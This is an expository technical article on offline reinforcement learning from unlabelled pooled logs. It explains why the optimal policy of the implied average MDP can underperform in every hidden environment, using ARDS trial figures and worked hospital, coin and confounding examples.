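# Training one policy on pooled data from hidden environments: why the optimum for the average MDP can be worse in every environment

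## Pooled logs, hidden environments and what a single policy is asked to do

Offline reinforcement learning learns a rule for making a sequence of decisions from records of past decisions, without trying out any actions during learning. Hospitals, robotics groups and websites hold large stores of such records, often from several sources that respond differently to the same action, such as patients with different biology, sites with different equipment or simulators with different settings. If the records don't identify their sources, a standard method treats the pooled data as coming from a single source and computes the best rule for that source.

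### Two kinds of patient in one trial

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is an often fatal lung condition that doctors diagnose from clinical signs, not from its underlying biology. Famous, Delucchi and colleagues (2017), in *Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Subphenotypes Respond Differently to Randomized Fluid Management Strategy*, reanalysed a trial that had randomly assigned 1,000 ARDS patients to generous ("liberal") or restricted ("conservative") fluids. They fitted a statistical model to blood markers and clinical measurements from before treatment, which separated 727 patients with lower inflammation from 273 with higher inflammation and low blood pressure. The choice of fluid strategy had opposite effects on mortality in the two groups. The article's original text swapped the two strategies, so the table uses the 90-day mortality figures from the corrected abstract. Its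 last column weights the groups by their size.

| Rule | Lower inflammation | Higher inflammation | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal fluids for everyone | 26% | 40% | 29.8% |
| Conservative fluids for everyone | 18% | 50% | 26.7% |
| Each group gets its better strategy | 18% | 40% | 24.0% |

The trial's main analysis had found no difference in 60-day mortality between the strategies, so the pooled survival figures gave a clinician little reason to choose one over the other. The clinician also couldn't have looked up the patient's group. *Bedside identification of subphenotypes in acute respiratory failure (PHIND)* (Reddy, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports the first study to sort ARDS patients into these groups at the bedside, using a benchtop blood analyser that takes about an hour. The study classified 490 patients, 89 of them as highly inflamed, and 51% of that group died within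 60 days, compared with 28% of the rest. Treatment records from before such a test don't include the patient's group.

All the evidence that the groups respond differently to treatment is retrospective, as Reddy and colleagues point out. In *Inflammatory Subphenotypes for Fluid Management in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, Pensier and Lorne (2026) warn against treating every patient according to the group average, because some highly inflamed patients have a failing right heart and may tolerate liberal fluids worst of all. Each "kind of patient" here is probably a mixture of finer kinds.

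### One decision process, and learning from its logs

The usual model for repeated decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). In the finite-horizon version, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out in a tutorial, an episode consists of H decisions. At step h the decision maker sees a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a). The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A Markov policy π likewise chooses its action from the current state and step only. Its value function is the reward it can expect from step h to the end:

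V_h^π(s) = E[ r_h + r_{h+1} + … + r_H | s_h = s ].

The Bellman equation splits this sum into the reward now and the value of wherever the process goes next. For a policy that takes the action a = π_h(s),

V_h^π(s) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}^π(s′), with V_{H+1}^π = 0.

Backward induction finds an optimal policy by choosing the action that maximizes the right-hand side, starting at step H and working back to step 1. It works because a single MDP has a Markov policy that is optimal from every state, so remembering earlier steps doesn't help. The fluid trial is the smallest possible instance, with H = 1, two actions, and a reward of 1 if the patient is alive at day 90.

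In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a set of trajectories (s_1, a_1, r_1, …, s_H, a_H, r_H) that some logging policy produced, and must return a policy without acting in the environment. The simplest method counts how often each state followed each state-action pair, uses those frequencies as the transition probabilities P̂, and runs backward induction.

That fails for actions the log rarely contains, which is the problem of coverage. Chi and colleagues measure it by the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the optimal policy visits a pair and how often the log does:

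C = max over (s, a) of d_opt(s, a) / d_log(s, a).

A value near 1 means that the log looks like the work of an expert. If the log never contains an action the optimal policy needs, C is infinite. Pessimism is the common remedy. It subtracts a penalty b_h(s, a), large where the pair has few samples, from the estimated value of an action:

Q̂_h(s, a) = max{ r_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P̂_h(s′ | s, a) V̂_{h+1}(s′) − b_h(s, a), 0 }.

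An action that looks good only because of three lucky records is then no longer chosen. Chi and colleagues study MDPs that have no fixed end and discount later rewards by a factor γ. In this setting, a pessimistic method needs about S·C / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the optimum, where S is the number of states, and no method can do substantially better.

The guarantee compares the learned policy with the optimum of the MDP that generated the data, so it assumes that there was only one such MDP. Pessimism guards against thin data but does not address that assumption. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a 2026 study of records from several hospitals, uses conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, and cautions that this method "cannot remove treatment-selection bias, residual confounding,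 or measurement error". The study lists clinicians' judgment and the hidden course of the disease among the things its records may not fully capture.

### Several decision processes behind one log

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) named the setting with several sources. A contextual MDP is a family of MDPs, M_c, that share their states and actions but differ in their transitions P_c and rewards r_c. The index c is the context, or environment. It is fixed throughout an episode, and the learner does not observe it. The paper's examples are a diabetes patient, whose sugar levels change over time in a way that depends on age and gender, and a website visitor whose profile the site does not have. The paper allows the environment to be chosen in any way, even adversarially. Analyzing averages requires more structure, so from here on environment c occurs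 with probability p(c), and all environments share the same starting state s_1.

The same problem appears under other names. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it as a special kind of partially observable MDP, a decision process in which part of the state is hidden, and gives the example of video games that generate a new level for each episode. *Multi-model Markov decision processes* (Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, 2021) approaches it from operations research, where a planner has several competing models of one disease. Here the environment stays fixed during an episode, unlike in the related problem studied in *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026), where it can change, as the wind around a robot does.

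Write V_c(π) for the value of policy π from s_1 in environment c. The averaged value of π is

J(π) = Σ_c p(c) V_c(π).

In the fluid trial, V_c(π) is a group's survival rate, and J(π) is one minus the last column of the table. The weights p(c) depend on the population. Highly inflamed patients made up 27% of the fluid trial and 18% of the patients Reddy and colleagues classified at the bedside. At the trial's death rates, conservative fluids are the better single rule if that share is below 44%, and liberal fluids are better if it is above.

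Pooled data combine trajectories from all the environments but omit c. The logging policy may or may not have used c. A random draw, as in the trial, is context-blind because the probability of each action in a given state is the same in every environment. A physician who notices that a patient looks septic and acts on it without recording it is context-aware.

### Three policies that are easy to confuse

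One possible target is the best policy for each environment, the π that maximises V_c(π) for a given c. A policy's component gap is how far it falls short of the best policy in that environment. For conservative fluids in the highly inflamed group, the component gap is 10 percentage points. This target is a collection of policies, and using it requires knowing c at the time of the decision. Hallak and colleagues used it as their benchmark and noted that the learner loses some reward in every new episode before it has identified the environment, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do not use this target. They cite a proof that for some families of environments no learner can find the best policy for each one, even if it can experiment during training, and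 they argue that a learner with only a log is at a greater disadvantage.

What they pursue instead is the single Markov policy with the highest averaged value J(π). The distance from that maximum is a policy's averaged gap. The two gaps are linked, because the best value attainable in each environment does not depend on which policy one is assessing:

average component gap of π = (Σ_c p(c) max V_c − max J) + (max J − J(π)).

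The first bracket is the value of knowing the environment, which Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, call the expected value of perfect information. The second is the averaged gap. Giving everyone liberal fluids has an average component gap of 5.8 points, of which 2.7 come from not knowing the patient's type and 3.1 from choosing the worse of the two uniform rules. Given what a clinician could see, a better policy could remove only the 3.1 points.

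Maximising J is much harder than solving an ordinary MDP. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, explain why backward induction fails. The best action in a state at step 5 depends on which environments are likely among the episodes that reach it. That in turn depends on the actions at steps 1 to 4, which backward induction has not yet chosen. The problem is NP-hard even when every P_c and r_c is given in full, so no known method solves all large instances efficiently.

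The remaining candidate is the optimal policy of the average MDP, a single decision process whose transitions and rewards are averages of those of the environments. J averages the returns a policy earns over whole episodes in each real environment, whereas the average MDP averages the parameters before any episode is run, and the resulting process may not describe any real patient or robot. Steimle and colleagues call a version with fixed weights the "mean value problem". They treat it as a simpler substitute for the original problem and measure the resulting loss by the difference in J. With pooled logs, the substitution happens without anyone choosing it. Wang and colleagues prove that merged data without environment labels fit an average MDP whose weights depend on how the loggers acted, so a standard method moves toward that MDP's optimal policy.

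### Which goal asks for which policy

The average-case goal is to find the policy that maximises J. This is the natural aim when the next patient comes from the same population as the patients in the log and a gain in one group can make up for a loss in another. In the fluid trial, that policy gives everyone conservative fluids.

A worst-case objective selects the policy with the highest minimum V_c(π) across the environments. Of the two uniform rules, it selects liberal fluids, because mortality in the worse-off group is 40% rather than 50%. Min-max regret, a related criterion in Steimle and colleagues' comparison, minimizes the largest component gap. It also selects liberal fluids, whose largest gap is 8 points, against 10 for conservative fluids. A third criterion ignores a chosen fraction of the probability. If that fraction is 30%, it excludes the highly inflamed group, and the choice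 returns to conservative fluids. The same table can therefore support either treatment, depending on how much weight a harmed minority gets, and more data would not determine that weight.

Robust methods, the standard tools for worst-case goals, usually let an imagined adversary pick the worst transition probabilities separately for every state and action. This makes the computation tractable but the policies overcautious, as both Steimle and colleagues and Su and Petrik note. A hidden environment is more constrained, because a single value of c determines all the transition probabilities.

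Under an adaptive goal, the policy can also use what has happened so far in the episode to infer c. Such a history-dependent policy can reach a higher J than any Markov policy, and with enough decisions per episode it may come close to the best policy for each environment. When H = 1, it can't do this because there are no earlier steps to learn from. Steimle and colleagues, like Su and Petrik, keep to Markov policies because these are easier to implement.

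None of these goals is to find the optimum of the average MDP. It matters here because a standard method computes it from unlabelled logs.

In the fluid trial this does not harm the average-case goal. Each patient's treatment was a single decision made at random, so the pooled death rates estimate the last column of the table, and a method with no information about inflammation types would still choose conservative fluids. In ordinary treatment logs, clinicians choose for reasons that may not be recorded, and they choose again every few hours. The questions are then how far the averaged value of the average MDP's optimum can fall below that of the best single Markov policy, whether that optimum can do worse than some simple alternative in every real environment, how the loss depends on the differences between environments, and what a learner with only the log can do about it.

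## How pooled data come to describe one average MDP

The proof of Proposition 4.1, Wang and colleagues' result about merged data, uses the probability that a record of state s and action a at step h came from environment c. Pooling removes the environment label, but some environments produce a given record more often than others, and Bayes' rule converts those frequencies into this probability.

### The data weights

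Suppose that each logged trajectory starts with a random draw of an environment c, with probability p(c), and that a logging policy then acts in M_c for H steps. Let μ_{c,h}(s, a) be the probability that a trajectory logged in environment c is in state s and takes action a at step h. Among all logged trajectories, a share p(c) μ_{c,h}(s, a) come from c and pass through that state and action at that step. Dividing by the share that pass through it from any environment gives the data weight of c:

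w_h(c | s, a) = p(c) μ_{c,h}(s, a) / Σ_k p(k) μ_{k,h}(s, a).

Within environment c, the next state is s′ with probability P_{c,h}(s′ | s, a), whatever happened earlier. Summing over the environments that could have produced the record gives the pooled transition probability:

P̄_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ_c w_h(c | s, a) P_{c,h}(s′ | s, a) = Σ_c p(c) μ_{c,h}(s, a) P_{c,h}(s′ | s, a) / Σ_c p(c) μ_{c,h}(s, a).

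The average reward uses the same weights, so r̄_h(s, a) = Σ_c w_h(c | s, a) r_{c,h}(s, a). P̄ and r̄ define the average MDP. If a method estimates transitions by counting how often each next state followed (s, a), its estimate converges to P̄ as the log grows, because a fraction w_h(c | s, a) of the records it counts come from environment c.

The proof assumes that the environment is drawn anew for each trajectory and that the trajectories are independent. In Wang and colleagues' general model, an experimenter instead samples n environments and then collects K trajectories in each. If a log covers five hospitals, its averages describe those five hospitals, weighted by their shares of the trajectories, and may differ from the averages for hospitals in general. Independence also fails if the loggers revise their policy as records accumulate. The data weights then shift during the log, and no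 single average MDP describes every part of it.

If the logging policy is context-blind and Markov, its action probabilities cancel from the formula, so each environment's weight is the same for all actions in a state. The weights can still differ between states, because some environments lead to a given state more often than others. At step 1, where all trajectories share the starting state, the weights equal p(c). A context-aware logger also makes the weights differ between actions in the same state.

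### A log of 2,000 patients

A hypothetical hospital treats two equally common types of patient, A and B, which its doctors can't tell apart. They give treatment X to three quarters of the patients and treatment Y to the rest. After X, 10% of type A and 50% of type B worsen, while after Y, 50% of type A and 10% of type B do. Patients who stay stable recover, and those who worsen receive a rescue drug, which works for 20% of type A and 80% of type B.

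| | Type A | Type B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received X | 750 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Worsened after X | 75 | 375 | 450 |
| Recovered on the rescue drug after X | 15 | 300 | 315 (70%) |
| Received Y | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Worsened after Y | 125 | 25 | 150 |
| Recovered on the rescue drug after Y | 25 | 20 | 45 (30%) |
| All who worsened | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| All who recovered on the rescue drug | 40 | 320 | 360 (60%) |

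Half of the patients are type A, but only 200 of the 600 who worsened are, so in the state "worse" the data weights are 1/3 for type A and 2/3 for type B. The rescue drug's recovery rate is 0.2 for type A and 0.8 for type B, which gives the average MDP a rate of 1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.6. The prior-weighted average MDP, which uses p(c) instead, has a rate of 0.5. Neither average matches the recovery rate of any patient.

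The doctors were context-blind here, so the unequal weights come entirely from how the two types responded to the first treatment.

### Exact for the logged policy

The 60% figure is nevertheless right for one policy. Let μ_h(s, a) = Σ_c p(c) μ_{c,h}(s, a) be the share of all trajectories that are in s and take a at step h. The marginal logging policy π̄ chooses each action as often as it appears among the pooled records for that state and step:

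π̄_h(a | s) = μ_h(s, a) / Σ_b μ_h(s, b).

Running π̄ in the average MDP reproduces the logged frequencies at every step. At step 1 this is immediate, because the starting state is the same. If it holds at step h, the probability of reaching s′ at the next step is

Σ_{s,a} μ_h(s, a) P̄_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ_c p(c) Σ_{s,a} μ_{c,h}(s, a) P_{c,h}(s′ | s, a),

since μ_h(s, a) cancels the denominator of P̄_h. The right-hand side is the share of logged trajectories that are in s′ at step h + 1, and π̄ then splits them among actions as the log does. The same cancellation applies to rewards. The value of π̄ in the average MDP therefore equals the average return in the log.

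In the hospital, 1,760 of the 2,000 patients recovered, or 88%. The average MDP gives the same figure for the doctors' mixture of treatments, since 30% of patients worsen and 60% of those recover (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88). But it also gives 88% for treating everyone with X or everyone with Y, because pooled patients worsen equally often on both and it has only one recovery rate for the rescue drug. The true figures are 91% for X and 79% for Y, so the average MDP undervalues X by 3 points and overvalues Y by 9. These errors cancel only when three patients get X for every one who gets Y, as in the logged data.

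A learner looking for a better policy has to depart from that mixture. Kaelbling and colleagues noted in a 1996 survey, also called *Reinforcement Learning*, that if the observed process is not Markov, its transition probabilities depend on the policy in use. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, prove a related result for Q-learning, which updates its estimate of each action's value one step at a time. When the state it uses omits relevant information, a regularized version of Q-learning converges to the solution of an MDP that depends on how often the data-collecting policy visited each state.

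When the loggers know the context c, the exactness result still holds for the return they earned. But a policy that copies their overall action frequencies without knowing c may earn less in the real environments.

Some hidden variables leave the averages independent of the policy. In *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) study hidden factors that are "memoryless", meaning that they are independent of the past given the current state. A patient's passing discomfort may be one. The mixture of hidden values in a state is then the same whichever policy led there, so one averaged process is valid for every policy that uses only the observed state. Estimating that process correctly still requires logged actions that were not chosen based on the hidden factor. Their example of a persistent factor is socioeconomic status, which medical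 records capture poorly. A fixed environment also persists, so the mixture in a state can depend on earlier actions. In the hospital, type A makes up one sixth of the patients who worsen after X and five sixths of those who worsen after Y.

### What "not distinguishable" covers

From Proposition 4.1, Wang and colleagues conclude that unlabelled data from several environments are "not distinguishable" from data that the average MDP generated. Their proof establishes a specific property called compliance, which comes from Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* A dataset is compliant with an MDP if, at each step h of each trajectory τ, the reward and next state have the probabilities that the MDP assigns to the current state and action, even given

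- the states and actions at step h in trajectories 1 to τ, and
- the rewards and next states at step h in trajectories 1 to τ − 1.

All of these concern the same step h, and the list omits the earlier steps of trajectory τ. As written, the condition is weaker than the Markov property, although Jin and colleagues explain that it ensures that property. The hospital log is compliant with the average MDP, yet 70% of patients recover on the rescue drug after X and 30% after Y. These patients were in the same state at the same step and received the same drug, so in a real MDP the earlier treatment could not affect their chance of recovery.

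The same thing happens with coins, where there are no treatments or changing states. Suppose half the trajectories use a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and the other half use one that lands heads 10% of the time. There is one state and one action, "flip", and heads earns a reward of 1. Pooled over trajectories, half the flips at every step are heads, so the average MDP is a fair coin. In the average MDP, two flips in one trajectory match 50% of the time. In the real log they match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, because both come from the same coin. The log is still compliant, because the second flips in other trajectories give no information about which coin a given trajectory uses.

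The claim is therefore correct for data made up of separate steps but wrong for whole trajectories, unless each trajectory gives evidence about the environment only once. The ARDS fluid trial falls under this exception because it had one decision and one outcome per patient. No analysis of decisions and outcomes alone could have revealed two kinds of patient, and the reanalysis that found them needed measurements from before treatment.

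For context-blind Markov logging, there is a useful converse. Consider how the probability of a complete trajectory changes if a policy π replaces the logging policy π_log. It changes by the factor

Π_h π_h(a_h | s_h) / π_log,h(a_h | s_h),

which does not involve c, and the same factor applies in the average MDP. So if the logged trajectories have exactly the distribution that the average MDP would produce under π_log, the match carries over to every policy whose actions the log covers, and the average MDP values all of those policies correctly. Put the other way round, if the average MDP misjudges such a policy, whole trajectories must contain some evidence of it. With a context-aware logger, the factor depends on c and this reasoning breaks down. A log of single decisions can then be badly misleading without any statistical trace.

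### A test for hidden environments

We can test whether pooled data fit a single MDP by taking all records with the same step, state and action, splitting them by something earlier in the same trajectory, such as the previous action or reward, and comparing how often each reward and next state followed. In an MDP, the groups should differ only by chance. In the hospital log, the recovery rates differ by 40 points, which is more than eight standard errors. In 100 trajectories of two coin flips each, the average MDP implies that the flips match in about 50, give or take 5, but with the two coins they match in about 82.

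The signal weakens quickly as the environments become more alike. If the coins land heads with probability ½ + δ and ½ − δ, two flips of the same coin agree with probability ½ + 2δ². With probabilities of 55% and 45%, the flips agree only 50.5% of the time, and it takes about 40,000 two-flip trajectories for the excess over 50% to reach two standard errors. A 20-flip trajectory contains 190 pairs, so about 210 such trajectories give the same precision.

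*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) developed a formal test of the Markov property for states with many variables, where exact matches are rare. The test uses machine learning to predict both the next state and the previous state from the present one, then checks whether the errors of the two predictions are related. The errors are unrelated if the process is Markov.

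One of their experiments closely resembles the coin example. A tiger sits behind one of two doors for a whole episode, and at each step an agent listens and hears it on the correct side 70% of the time. The researchers generated 50, 100 or 200 episodes with 20 time points each. At a significance level of 10%, the test rejected the Markov assumption in well over half of the simulations in almost all settings, and more often with more episodes. When they added the tiger's true location to the state, which makes the process Markov, the rejection rate stayed close to 10% in almost all settings.

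A rejection does not by itself show that there are several environments. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes processes that become Markov once the state includes a few recent measurements from processes for which no fixed number may be enough. Shi and colleagues therefore repeat their test with increasingly long histories. For blood-sugar records of six people with type 1 diabetes, divided into hourly decisions, the test stopped rejecting at four hours of history (p = 0.068). They concluded that four hours were enough, and policies trained with that much history also had the best estimated value. With only six patients, this is weak evidence that all of them follow one process.

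A fixed environment, by contrast, keeps affecting outcomes however much history the state includes, but each added step makes the remaining effect harder to detect. For example, after the first ten flips in a trajectory, it is nearly certain which coin is being flipped, so the eleventh flip barely improves the prediction of the twelfth. The test in the tiger experiment also rejected less often as the history grew longer.

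Bruns-Smith and Zhou propose a simpler diagnostic that measures how much each additional past step reduces the error in predicting the next state. They get confidence intervals by resampling whole trajectories, which keeps each trajectory's steps together. They warn that an interval that includes zero does not certify that the process is Markov, though its upper end limits how much improvement the diagnostic could have missed. In the coin example, this diagnostic would find nothing because the state never changes and all the information is in the rewards. The remedy is to include the reward in the state, as Shi and colleagues suggest for their own test.

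An analyst can run the same comparison on actions by checking whether earlier steps help predict what the logger did in the current state. Both a context-aware logger and a doctor who reads the patient's chart can leave such a pattern, so this check needs more careful interpretation. Bruns-Smith and Zhou note that a logging policy could, in principle, make two dependencies cancel exactly and hide a persistent factor. They rule this out by assumption, as is standard in causal inference. If the test refutes the Markov property and an analyst suspects a persistent factor, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against their own method and recommend better measurement or a model with a hidden state.

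### What is lost when trajectories are cut up

Most standard methods can't use any of this evidence because they treat the log as a set of single transitions (s, a, r, s′), which is how *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL As Online RL Subroutines* (2025) defines an offline dataset. The basic pessimistic value iteration algorithm in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) also keeps the step number h, but its pessimistic update uses the log only through record counts, average rewards and next-state frequencies for each state and action at step h. None of these quantities depends on which record at step 1 belongs with which record at step 2. If two logged trajectories pass through the same state at the same step, swapping everything that follows changes neither these quantities nor the resulting policy. In the hospital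 log, one could swap the outcomes of patients who worsened until the rescue drug had a 60% success rate after both X and Y. The algorithm would return the same policy for the altered log, in which X really is no better than Y.

Wang and colleagues analyse a version of this algorithm by Jin and colleagues that replaces the table of counts with a linear function of known features. If a fixed logging policy explored well enough, the learned policy's shortfall in the average MDP shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of trajectories. This holds whether or not that MDP's optimum is a good policy in the real environments. Something similar happens in larger models. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) studies training on logs without rewards from several unlabelled environments. When the same state leads to different outcomes in the training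 data, the policies for different tasks interfere with one another and produce an "averaged policy".

Work on mixtures of Markov chains shows how little more the learner would need to keep. A Markov chain is a process with states but no actions, such as an environment in which a fixed Markov policy makes all the decisions. Frequencies of pairs of consecutive states can't separate several such chains, because one chain with the averaged transition probabilities reproduces them exactly. Runs of three states can. Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2023), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains with Quality Guarantees*, write the probability of seeing states i, j and k in a row as

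p(i, j, k) = Σ_c s_i^c M_ij^c M_jk^c,

where s_i^c is the probability of drawing chain c with starting state i, and M^c contains the transition probabilities of chain c. Both transitions in each term belong to the same chain, and this is the information that cutting destroys. They prove that these probabilities determine every chain in the mixture if, among other conditions, the chains are sufficiently connected and differ in their starting probabilities. The method also needs at least twice as many states as chains. Three is the shortest length for which this is possible, as *Markovletics* (2024) notes. A single trajectory isn't enough either, however long it is, because it follows only one of the chains. That is why *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) uses a mixture of two chains as a test case for learning from many trajectories.

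*Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to decision problems with two equally likely reward functions and shared transitions. Single steps give only the average reward probability, p₊. Products of two rewards from the same episode also give p₋, half the difference between the two functions. For the coins, p₊ = 0.5, and two flips in the same episode are both heads with probability ½ (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.41. Subtracting p₊² = 0.25 leaves p₋² = 0.16, so p₋ = 0.4, and p₊ ± p₋ gives the original 0.9 and 0.1.

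Their algorithm collects the pairs of steps it needs by interacting with the environment. A learner with only a log is limited to the pairs that the loggers visited in the same episode. Kwon and colleagues point out that some pairs can never occur together, so even unlimited data is not always enough to recover both reward functions.

A learner can also use the link between steps by training a history-dependent policy, which doesn't require identifying the environments or sorting trajectories into groups. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), on driving many different simulated vehicles with one policy, describes such policies as a way to capture hidden properties of the environment implicitly. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) applies the idea to a fixed log, training a value function that takes the history as input in place of an explicit estimate of the environment.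 In the hospital, such a method could learn that the rescue drug works 70% of the time after X and 30% after Y, and would correctly prefer X. The drawback is that fewer records share a whole history than share a current state, so each estimate rests on less data. Bruns-Smith and Zhou note that in the worst case the effective sample size falls exponentially with the number of past steps included.

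## Error from loggers who acted on unrecorded information

The doctors in the hospital example couldn't tell the two types of patient apart, but many real loggers are context-aware. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) point out in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* that the unrecorded signs a doctor acts on also affect whether the patient recovers, so the data mix the effect of a treatment with the doctor's reasons for giving it. Statisticians call this confounding and the unrecorded factor a confounder. When the environment is the confounder, the average MDP can be wrong even for a single decision.

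### A better action that looks worse

Take an episode with one decision, between actions a and b, in an environment that is equally likely to be easy or hard. Success earns a reward of 1. In the easy environment a succeeds 80% of the time and b 90%. In the hard one a succeeds 20% of the time and b 30%. The loggers recognise the environment and choose a in 90% of easy episodes but only 10% of hard ones. A log of 2,000 episodes then looks like this:

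| | Easy | Hard | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Succeeded with a | 720 (80%) | 20 (20%) | 740 (74%) |
| Chose b | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Succeeded with b | 90 (90%) | 270 (30%) | 360 (36%) |

A learner without environment labels has only the last column. The average MDP therefore gives a reward of 0.74 for a and 0.36 for b, so its optimal policy always chooses a. In the real environments, that policy earns 0.5 on average, while always choosing b earns 0.6. The learner's policy earns 0.1 less than always choosing b in both the easy and the hard environment, and its average is also below the loggers' 0.55. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are merged.

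The data weights cause the reversal. Nine tenths of the records of a come from the easy environment, and nine tenths of the records of b come from the hard one. For a single decision, the error in the pooled reward of an action a is

r̄(a) − Σ_c p(c) r_c(a) = Cov_c( μ_c(a), r_c(a) ) / μ(a),

where μ_c(a) is the probability that the loggers choose a in environment c, μ(a) is the average of that probability over environments, and the covariance weights each environment by p(c). Pooling flatters an action that the loggers favour where it does well. In the example the error is 0.12 / 0.5 = +0.24 for a and −0.24 for b. It disappears if the loggers choose the action equally often in every environment, as in the ARDS fluid trial, or if the action pays the same everywhere.

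A mild preference is enough to cause the reversal. If the loggers choose a with probability q in easy episodes and 1 − q in hard ones, the average rewards in the pooled data are 0.2 + 0.6q for a and 0.9 − 0.6q for b, so a looks better once q exceeds 7/12, or about 58%. The threshold is this low because b is only 0.1 better than a in each type of episode, while either action earns 0.6 more in easy episodes than in hard ones.

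### Two near-expert loggers and a bad policy

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem in a figure with two contexts, v and w, and three actions. As before, there is one decision and the contexts are equally likely. The table gives the figure's rewards and the share of each context's data that each action receives, where η is a small number. The last two rows follow from these rewards and shares.

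| | Upper action | Middle action | Lower action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in v | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Share of the data from v | 1 − η | η | 0 |
| Reward in w | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the data from w | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward in the average MDP | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Averaged value J | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each logger acts almost optimally in its own context, so the logged rewards are mostly high. The log records the upper action only in context v and the lower action only in context w, and each has a reward of 1 there. It never records the reward of −1 that each action has in the other context. An optimal policy of the average MDP chooses the upper or the lower action and has an averaged value of 0, while the middle action has an averaged value of 0.5.

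Wang and colleagues introduce the example as a case of environments with different transition probabilities, but the episode ends after one action, so transitions have no effect. The error arises because the loggers acted on their knowledge of the context. If they had chosen all three actions equally often in both contexts, the rewards in the average MDP would have been 0, 0.5 and 0, and the middle action would have been optimal.

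Always choosing the upper action beats the middle action by 1 in context v and loses to it by 2 in context w, so the policy is worse on average but, unlike in the Simpson example, not in every environment. Wang and colleagues also contrast offline reinforcement learning with imitation, which copies the loggers. In this example, copying the pooled action frequencies does hardly better, because it chooses the middle action only η/2 of the time and earns η/4.

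### Why more data and more pessimism don't help

With 1,000 records of each action, the estimates of 0.74 and 0.36 have margins of error of about 0.03. A log a hundred times larger would cut those margins tenfold without changing the estimates, so the learner would become more certain that a is better.

Each action has 1,000 records, so pessimism lowers both estimates by about the same amount and the ranking stays the same. The estimate for b is also too low, which no penalty can correct. In the example from Wang and colleagues, pessimism makes the middle action look even worse because it is the rarest in the log. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, use pessimism only for statistical uncertainty and treat confounding as a separate problem to be solved first. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic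 Reward Shaping* (2026) likewise finds that the state values from conservative Q-learning do not handle confounded data.

A quite different situation would produce the same log. Suppose there is only one environment, in which a succeeds 74% of the time and b 36%, and the loggers choose by tossing a coin. Half the records would again show a, with the same success rates, but a really would be better, by 0.38. A method that chose b after seeing this log would gain 0.1 if the loggers were context-aware and lose 0.38 if they were tossing coins. A learner that chooses a has therefore made no mistake in its calculations, because the log alone gives no reason to prefer b. It can find out that b is better only with information from outside the log.

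### Measuring how far the loggers depended on the hidden variable

An analyst who can't observe the hidden variable may still be willing to limit how strongly it influenced the loggers. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, use a common form of this limit, the sensitivity parameter Γ. Let π_b(a | s, u) be the probability that a logger who knows the hidden variable u chooses a in state s, and let π_b(a | s) be that probability averaged over u. For every state, action and value of u, the assumption is that

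1/Γ ≤ [ π_b(a | s, u) / (1 − π_b(a | s, u)) ] / [ π_b(a | s) / (1 − π_b(a | s)) ] ≤ Γ.

The two fractions in square brackets are odds, so Γ limits how much knowing u can change the odds of an action. If Γ = 1, the loggers are context-blind. In the Simpson example, they choose a with odds of 9 to 1 in the easy environment and even odds overall, so Γ = 9. The reversal begins at q = 7/12, where Γ is only 1.4.

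A value of Γ turns each pooled average into a range. Reweighting each record by π_b(a | s) / π_b(a | s, u) gives an action's true averaged value, and the assumption limits that weight to an interval. With Γ = 9 and actions that the loggers chose equally often overall, the interval runs from 5/9 to 5. The value of a is lowest when every successful record has a weight of 5/9, which yields 0.74 × 5/9 = 0.41. It is highest when every failure has that weight, which yields 1 − 0.26 × 5/9 = 0.86. The same steps give a range of 0.20 to 0.64 for b. The ranges contain the true values, 0.5 for a and 0.6 for b, but they overlap, so we can't tell from them which action is better.

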